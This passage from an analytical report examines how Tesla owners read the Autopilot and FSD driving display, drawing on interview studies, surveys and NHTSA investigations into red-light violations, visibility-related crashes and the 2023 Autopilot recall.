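Forty-six interviewees described a risk of becoming complacent when using Autopilot, and the researchers define complacency as failing to monitor the system. One said they had gone 44 miles without looking up, and another took their eyes off the road for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email. Twenty-one described driving hands-free for longer than the system allows, in some cases with a weight on the steering wheel. Fifteen described letting their minds wander or nodding off.

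The researchers found no such complacency with FSD Beta. Twenty-five people said it increased their workload, and 19 found it stressful. One driver had to take over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another estimated that they gave Autopilot about 80% of their normal attention and FSD Beta about 200%.

Yet FSD Beta had the more detailed display, so a detailed display isn't enough to make people complacent when the car keeps making mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate the display's effect, because FSD Beta also drove on harder roads and came with stronger warnings. It also doesn't cover detailed displays paired with software that rarely errs, where over-trust is more likely.

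Forty-seven people said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, including one who counted other drivers using their phones. Nordhoff and colleagues caution that complacency and fatigue may make drivers less aware even when they report being more aware. One owner was talking to someone and looked up to see a block of Styrofoam in the road, which the car then ran over. The owner concluded that the car hadn't detected it. If the display had shown an empty lane, a driver would have had to look at the road as well to notice the failure.

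### What owners said about the screen

The clearest remarks about the display appear in a later analysis of the same interviews, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines whether Tesla's software behaves as people expect and whether drivers understand their responsibility for it, and quotes four owners who mention the display.

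One owner constantly compares what the car detects with their own view and looks for things it hasn't detected yet. They judged the display about 95% accurate. The owner's wording resembles that of an interview question about monitoring the car and its surroundings, so they apparently consider the comparison part of supervising.

The 95% figure for how much the car detects is probably too high, because the owner can check only the objects they have noticed. Suppose a driver passes 100 road users and notices 90, of which the display shows 86. The display seems about 96% complete to the driver, but if it shows only two of the ten they overlooked, it is actually 88% complete. People and cameras both struggle with dark or partly hidden objects, so the driver is likely to miss the cases in which the car needs the most supervision. The owner didn't say whether an object missing from the screen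 had ever made them brake.

**Feeling reassured.** Another owner feels safer because the screen shows what the car perceives. In Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, the same owner describes braking whenever the car slows too late for a stop sign, so feeling reassured had not stopped them from intervening. However, drivers can feel the car approaching a stop sign too fast, but if it fails to detect a pedestrian, they may get no such cue until it is almost too late.

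**Replacing a missing view.** A third owner has no sight on their right side and relies on the screen and blind-spot features to avoid merging into other vehicles. If the car missed a motorcycle on the right, the screen would show an empty lane, and this owner would have more trouble than most drivers checking the lane themselves. They may still be safer with the display, since a picture that is usually right is better than none. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), another analysis of the interviews, found that people with physical or visual impairments felt safer using automation than driving manually.

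One owner's visualization rebooted about every three seconds and set off a loud, false collision warning each time, though the car didn't slow down. The owner recognized this as a software problem but thought a less informed driver wouldn't know what to do.

In these quotes, no owner mentions a phantom on the screen, a flickering figure or the planned path. Owners complained about phantom braking, but they described what the car did. One said that the car sometimes "thinks" an oncoming vehicle is moving into its lane. The quote doesn't show whether the owner saw this on the display or guessed it from the braking. Another, who had to steer around a piece of wood, suggested that the car alert drivers when it is uncertain about debris.

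### From the picture to the car's next action

An owner could easily conclude that the car will react to any object shown on the screen. None of the quoted owners says this outright, but the reassured owner comes closest, adding that the car's perception helps avoid dangerous situations. The table compares this inference with two that owners could draw from a gap in the display.

| Possible inference | When it is wrong | Closest remark in the interviews |
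|---|---|---|
| It is on the screen, so the car will react | The car has detected the object but plans or brakes badly | Seeing what the car perceives gives the owner confidence |
| It isn't on the screen, so the car won't react | The display has left out something that the driving software uses | The owner looks for things the car hasn't spotted yet |
| It isn't on the screen, so nothing is there | The car has missed the object | The screen helps the owner avoid merging into someone on their blind side |

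Some of these mistakes are more dangerous than others. A driver who wrongly expects the car to yield to a pedestrian may brake too late, and one who assumes a lane is empty because the screen shows nothing there may steer into another vehicle. Wrongly expecting the car to ignore a pedestrian will only make the driver hold a foot over the brake unnecessarily. Expecting the car to ignore whatever the display omits is therefore a useful habit, even though the car sometimes responds to things it does not show.

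The interviews can't show how common any of these inferences is. Suryana and colleagues searched 99 of the transcripts for combinations of words related to emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They didn't search for "screen" or "visualization", so they would have missed owners who discussed the display without using the combinations they searched for. They classified the remarks about checking the display and feeling reassured by it under blind-spot monitoring, although both owners seem to mean the whole picture on the display. Three of the 99 are quoted as using the picture to judge their surroundings or the car's perception, but there may be more who did.

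### What makes owners take over

If owners often took over because of gaps in the display, they might mention them when explaining why. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analyzed the interviewees' answers to that question. Drivers took over when they expected a failure, when the car steered erratically or chose the wrong lane, and when they didn't trust it on an unfamiliar road. Some also did so because a passenger was uncomfortable or to avoid angering other drivers.

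The researchers kept only reasons that at least five people gave. None of their categories for how drivers judge the automation covers objects missing from the screen. Owners apparently rely more on the car's movements and the road ahead than on the display. But the category for expected failures doesn't record why drivers expected them, so the display may sometimes have contributed.

Unexpected behavior doesn't always make owners feel unsafe. In their 2024 paper, Suryana and colleagues sorted remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane by whether the car did what the driver wanted. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

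| | Driver felt safe | Driver felt unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The car did what the driver wanted | 41 | 0 |
| The car did something else | 13 | 37 |

In about a quarter of the cases in which the car did something else, the driver still felt safe. Some said they could easily take over. Others believed the car knew better. One owner said Autopilot often moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be, and concluded that this was no coincidence. Such an owner might also trust a maneuver when the screen shows no reason for it. That would be risky, because choosing lanes well is weak evidence that a car can detect pedestrians.

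Owners were less forgiving of safety features. In the 2025 analysis, Suryana and colleagues found no driver who viewed a feature such as emergency braking positively when it did not work the way Tesla describes.

One owner had stopped trusting Autopilot because it often chose the wrong lane. Advance notice helped them regain confidence, as they let the car suggest lane changes and confirmed each one. This fits the argument for asking drivers to approve maneuvers, although the car's lane choices may also have improved in the meantime.

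Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that correctly understanding what the automation could and couldn't do did not guarantee that owners used it properly. The driver quoted in their title admits to over-trusting Autopilot and using it "too liberally". Many interviewees knew they had to stay alert but relaxed on familiar highways anyway. A display could therefore teach owners where the software is weak without making them watch the road more closely.

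### What surveys add

Surveys can reach more people than long interviews but reveal less about how people reason. Dikmen's thesis at the University of Waterloo reported a survey of Tesla drivers carried out before FSD Beta existed. The respondents were early adopters who trusted the automation highly. They often experienced failures but felt comfortable dealing with them.

Drivers who report high trust despite frequent failures aren't necessarily over-trusting the system, since continuing to use it could be reasonable if the failures were mild and drivers corrected them easily. But drivers can only feel comfortable about failures they noticed, so the result provides little evidence about silent failures that happened to cause no harm.

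A later questionnaire, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), found much less misuse than the interviews. Only 1% of respondents said they rarely monitored the road, and another 1% reported sleeping during partially automated driving. The questions partly explain the difference, since someone who usually watches the road but occasionally reads an email would not tick "rarely" but could count as complacent in the interviews. However, more respondents reported texting, making calls and looking at the landscape with partial automation than in manual driving.

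In the questionnaire, people who felt safer also trusted the automation more. People one standard deviation higher in perceived safety were about 0.69 standard deviations higher in trust (the standardized coefficient), with the model's other variables held constant. A display that makes owners feel safer could therefore raise their trust even if the car drives no better, but the survey can't establish this because trust may also make people feel safer.

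### How far the accounts apply to other owners

The interviewees were enthusiasts, many with technical jobs, and some drove specifically to test FSD Beta. They probably study the display more than someone who bought the car for its price or range, so ordinary owners may be less likely to compare the screen with the road. The enthusiasts may also forgive more of the software's mistakes.

These interviewees were frank about falling asleep, fooling the steering sensor and relying on Autopilot after drinking, though people don't always remember or admit what they do at the wheel. The counts of misuse for this group are more likely to be too low than too high, because nobody had to answer a yes-or-no question about each behavior. None of these studies included interviews with robotaxi passengers.

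The age of the interviews matters most for findings about what owners infer from the display. Suryana and colleagues published their main analysis in 2025, but the owners were describing software from 2022, before Tesla's end-to-end network made the display a less reliable guide to how the car would drive. Owners who had learned from the older software that the car reacts to whatever is on the screen would have seen nothing on the display to suggest that this had become less certain.

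## Complaints, crash files and safety investigations

Most of the mistakes that owners describe in interviews caused no harm. NHTSA's files cover more serious cases. The agency collects complaints from owners, and its Standing General Order requires carmakers to report certain crashes with driving automation in use. If the agency sees a pattern, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. Two of its investigations of FSD deal partly with what drivers can learn from the screen.

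### Running red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured.

Eighteen complaints and one media report concern red lights. They allege the car didn't stay stopped for the whole red phase, didn't stop fully, or didn't "accurately detect and display the correct traffic signal state". NHTSA doesn't give separate numbers for these allegations, so very few of the 19 may mention the screen. Some owners also said FSD didn't warn them what it would do as it approached the light.

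What the screen showed helps investigators locate the error, and it determines whether the driver had any chance of anticipating it.

| Screen while the real light is red | Likely error if the car goes | Could the screen have warned the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | The software read the light correctly but planned badly, or the driving network didn't use the displayed light | No. The correct picture is falsely reassuring |
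| Green light | The software misread the light or picked one for another lane | Yes, if the driver compares the two before the car moves |
| No light | The software missed the light, or the display left it out | Perhaps, but many gaps are harmless |

Individual complaints rarely help to choose between these rows. One complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345*, says a couple had driven for about two hours in Florida and FSD had performed well for "98% of the journey". The car then waited at a red light for about 45 seconds, first in its lane, and suddenly accelerated through it. In another, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (2025), the owner's Model Y stopped at a red light to turn left and then went, forcing cross traffic to brake hard. Both accounts describe the light and the car's movement but not what the screen showed.

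The first Tesla had no car in front of it, so it probably stopped because its software detected the red light. The software may have misread the light later, perhaps by taking a green arrow for the car's own signal, or it may have started the car despite reading the light correctly. Only a misreading would have been likely to appear on the screen.

In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974*, a third owner went further and named a cause, saying that dashcam footage confirmed FSD had failed to recognize a red light and had taken the wrong path. But a dashcam films only the road, so footage of a car driving through a red light fits all three rows of the table.

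TribLive quotes a more informative complaint from a Houston driver, who said that FSD ran red lights and stopped at green ones. This suggests that the software was misreading signals, since a car that failed to detect them would have no reason to stop at a green light. If so, the screen may have shown the wrong color, although the driver doesn't mention the screen in the quoted passage.

### How much warning the screen could give

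Several drivers corrected the error by braking. In *NHTSA Complaint #11694506*, the owner of a 2021 Model S reports stopping the car at two red lights within three hours and getting no alert either time. The driver in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11709468* (2026) braked when a new Model Y started moving at a red left-turn light, then drove home without FSD. These drivers evidently reacted to the car's movement.

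A driver in that position has little time. Suppose the car accelerates from the stop line at 2 m/s² and the nearest lane of cross traffic is 5 meters ahead. Hard braking at 7 m/s² will keep the car out of that lane only if it begins within about two seconds of the car starting to move. An attentive driver can brake in time, but one who is reading the screen may not.

The screen could help more when the car approaches a light at speed. At 15 m/s, a car that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², starts slowing 37.5 meters before the line. A driver who notices only that the car isn't slowing has about 1.4 seconds before even hard braking is too late. If the screen wrongly showed the light as green from 60 meters away, a driver who noticed the error would have another 1.5 seconds, doubling the time to respond. But the driver would have to look at the screen during those 1.5 seconds and compare it with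 the real light.

NHTSA also counted six crashes in which a Tesla on FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, four of which caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the place, such as its signal layout or the map data, repeatedly caused the software to make errors. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

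The other main group of reports concerns cars that entered lanes of oncoming traffic. NHTSA cites 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of this kind, which partly overlap with the other groups. Some of the cars appeared to change into the opposing lane with little notice to the driver. A path preview might have shown the driver the planned lane change, if it had appeared early enough.

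### What NHTSA asked about the interface

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect broadly, including responses to signals, signs or lane markings that may break traffic law. The definition also covers failure to give the driver "accurate, conspicuous, and timely" indications of the system's intended actions. A poor display of those actions can therefore be part of the defect even if the driver intervenes in time to prevent a violation.

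For each reported incident, NHTSA asked for any available videos and recordings of the center display. For each alleged crash it also wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with:

- what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map;
- which signals, signs and markings the car indicated to the driver, and how;
- what the system planned to do, and how it indicated the plan;
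- how the system classified the driver's attention, whether it detected hands on the wheel, and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated.

With such a timeline, investigators could place a crash in the right row of the table above and tell whether the driver had any useful warning. NHTSA separately asked Tesla to describe conflicts between the system's indications and its planned responses. This covers cases where the screen shows a red light and the car is about to drive through it.

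The agency also wanted an image of every visual alert as the driver would see it, along with how long the alert lasts and how long after detection it appears. It asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported a five-week extension. NHTSA granted at least the fourth partial extension in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated March 20. The case was still a preliminary evaluation then, and NHTSA had not announced a finding on whether the display was accurate.

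### Impaired cameras and late alerts

The second investigation concerns a failure that is harder for drivers to see. FSD relies on cameras, and sun glare, fog and airborne dust can impair them. Tesla added software to detect this impairment when it began to drop radar in 2021. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD software to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, and six more incidents that the agency planned to analyze. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, NHTSA writes,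 FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path."

When the software loses a vehicle it had detected, the vehicle eventually disappears from a display that draws tracked objects, and the driver may notice the change. But if the software never detected the vehicle, the display shows an empty lane throughout. Fog or dust also makes it harder for the driver to check the display against the road, because the vehicle may be barely visible through the windshield. Glare can be less of a problem if the driver can lower a visor and see what the camera can't.

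NHTSA hasn't published what the screens showed in these crashes. Smoothing may have kept a vehicle on the display after the system lost track of it, or the display may never have shown the vehicle. NHTSA's findings therefore support the claim that drivers needed better warning, but they can't establish whether the display misled anyone.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know which cars had the update.

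### The alert that changed color

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

Request 14 concerns the "FSD Degraded" alert. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what studies it did on drivers' ability to recognize and respond to the need to take over. NHTSA doesn't say in the letter whether the changes were part of the update that Tesla began in June 2024.

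NHTSA is right to ask for evidence that supports removing the alert's sound. A silent notice works only if the driver sees it, and the drivers in Banks and colleagues' study sometimes didn't respond to one until a tone sounded, although glare or fog may make drivers more alert than an ordinary motorway does. There could still be a reasonable case for a quieter alert. If the old one went off often and nothing usually happened, drivers may have learned to ignore it, and a mild notice would suit a slight loss of visibility.

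The color and sound also matter only when the system recognizes the problem early. Restoring the chime wouldn't have helped in a crash where no alert came, and a louder alert just before impact would have made little difference.

Other requests concern the driving display more directly. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the number of visibility alerts, divided into visual alerts, alerts with sound, and messages that drivers don't see. It also asks for simulated recreations of what the screen showed before and during the crash, and for drawings of the planned path and the road users around it. Comparing the two would show whether the path ran through a vehicle that was missing from the screen. A recreation is weaker evidence than a recording because it depends on Tesla having kept the right data and running the same software.

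In Request 16, NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced phantom detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes increased missed detections. A driver might take the smoother ride as a sign of better perception, even if the car had also become more likely to miss a real vehicle.

The agency also asks how well owners' expectations match what FSD can do in poor visibility, a question of calibrated trust. The display is only one influence on those expectations. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed this might see an empty lane on the screen during a snowstorm and assume the road was clear.

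Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports on an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of cameras. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, but this is a guess, because only the document's title and NHTSA's brief description are public.

Most of the answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved eight of them to September 23, including the crash-by-crash data and the full list of alerts. The answer about the yellow alert was still due in August.

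### The 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA had already completed one long investigation of how Tesla keeps drivers attentive. It opened the investigation after Teslas on Autopilot struck stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes (NHTSA, 2024). The investigation led to a recall of about two million US cars in December 2023.

Tesla's remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers turn Autosteer, its steering function, on and off. The update also added checks on drivers' attention, both when they turn on Autosteer and when they use it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly fail to stay attentive can temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

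In its closing report, NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". It also found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to be more confident in it because it did so much of the driving and was easy to engage. The agency called this a mismatch between weak controls on Autopilot's use and its extensive authority over the car.

That finding makes simpler engagement an odd remedy. If ease of engagement had encouraged too much confidence, making the system even easier to engage wouldn't reduce that confidence. It may, however, prevent the failed attempts that left some of Banks and colleagues' drivers believing that Autopilot was on. Larger alerts address the separate problem of drivers overlooking messages. Neither change gives drivers more information about what the car has failed to detect.

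In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The crashes don't show that the update had no effect, because even an effective update wouldn't prevent every crash. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads.

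### A crash with a record of detections and gaze

The fullest public record of what a car detected and where its driver looked comes from a test vehicle. In March 2018, an Uber car with experimental automation killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

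The software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 meters away. It tracked her until the crash but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Video from inside the car shows the operator looking down for most of the last six seconds, then looking up about one second before impact.

The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's interface. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

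The NTSB's main findings don't establish what the interface showed at that moment. If it drew detections as they arrived, it would have shown an object ahead for more than five seconds, with its type changing repeatedly. Those changes would have been a sign of trouble. Smoothing the object's type could have removed that sign and made it look as if the car had the object under control. Either way, an operator who wasn't looking at the interface would have missed what it showed.

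### What the files leave out

Complaints are voluntary and unverified, and people file more of them when a problem is in the news. The number of complaints about traffic violations rose from 44 to 62 in the two months after NHTSA opened PE25012. The software may have made more errors in those months, but publicity could also explain much of the rise.

The files are also biased toward errors that owners can see. Driving through a red light frightens everyone in the car, but a failure by the cameras to detect a distant truck in fog goes unnoticed if the truck turns off in time. This may be why NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the visibility investigation, whose nine crashes were all reported by other sources.

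These numbers can't be turned into an incident rate. Eighteen red-light complaints among 2.9 million cars is about six per million cars, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights those cars met on FSD, or how many owners had the same experience and didn't report it. If one in 500 affected owners filed a complaint (an invented figure), the 18 complaints would represent 9,000 incidents. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage on FSD, which would provide part of the data needed to calculate a rate.

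Crash reports also have gaps. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labeling may have caused an undercount of the visibility crashes. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst cases may be missing from the company's statistics.

The public sees even less, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the visibility investigation were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that more people had died in crashes with Autopilot or FSD reportedly on, and again questioned how much the redacted records reveal. Recordings of the center display would be the best evidence yet of whether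 it warned or misled drivers, but outsiders may never see them.

For judging displays, the most important cases missing from these records are those where the display helped a driver catch an error in time. A driver who sees the screen show a green light when the real one is red, and brakes early, has no crash to report and little reason to complain. The drivers who did report catching an error had usually felt the car move first. The complaints in NHTSA's files could therefore be much the same whether a display prevented many crashes or none.
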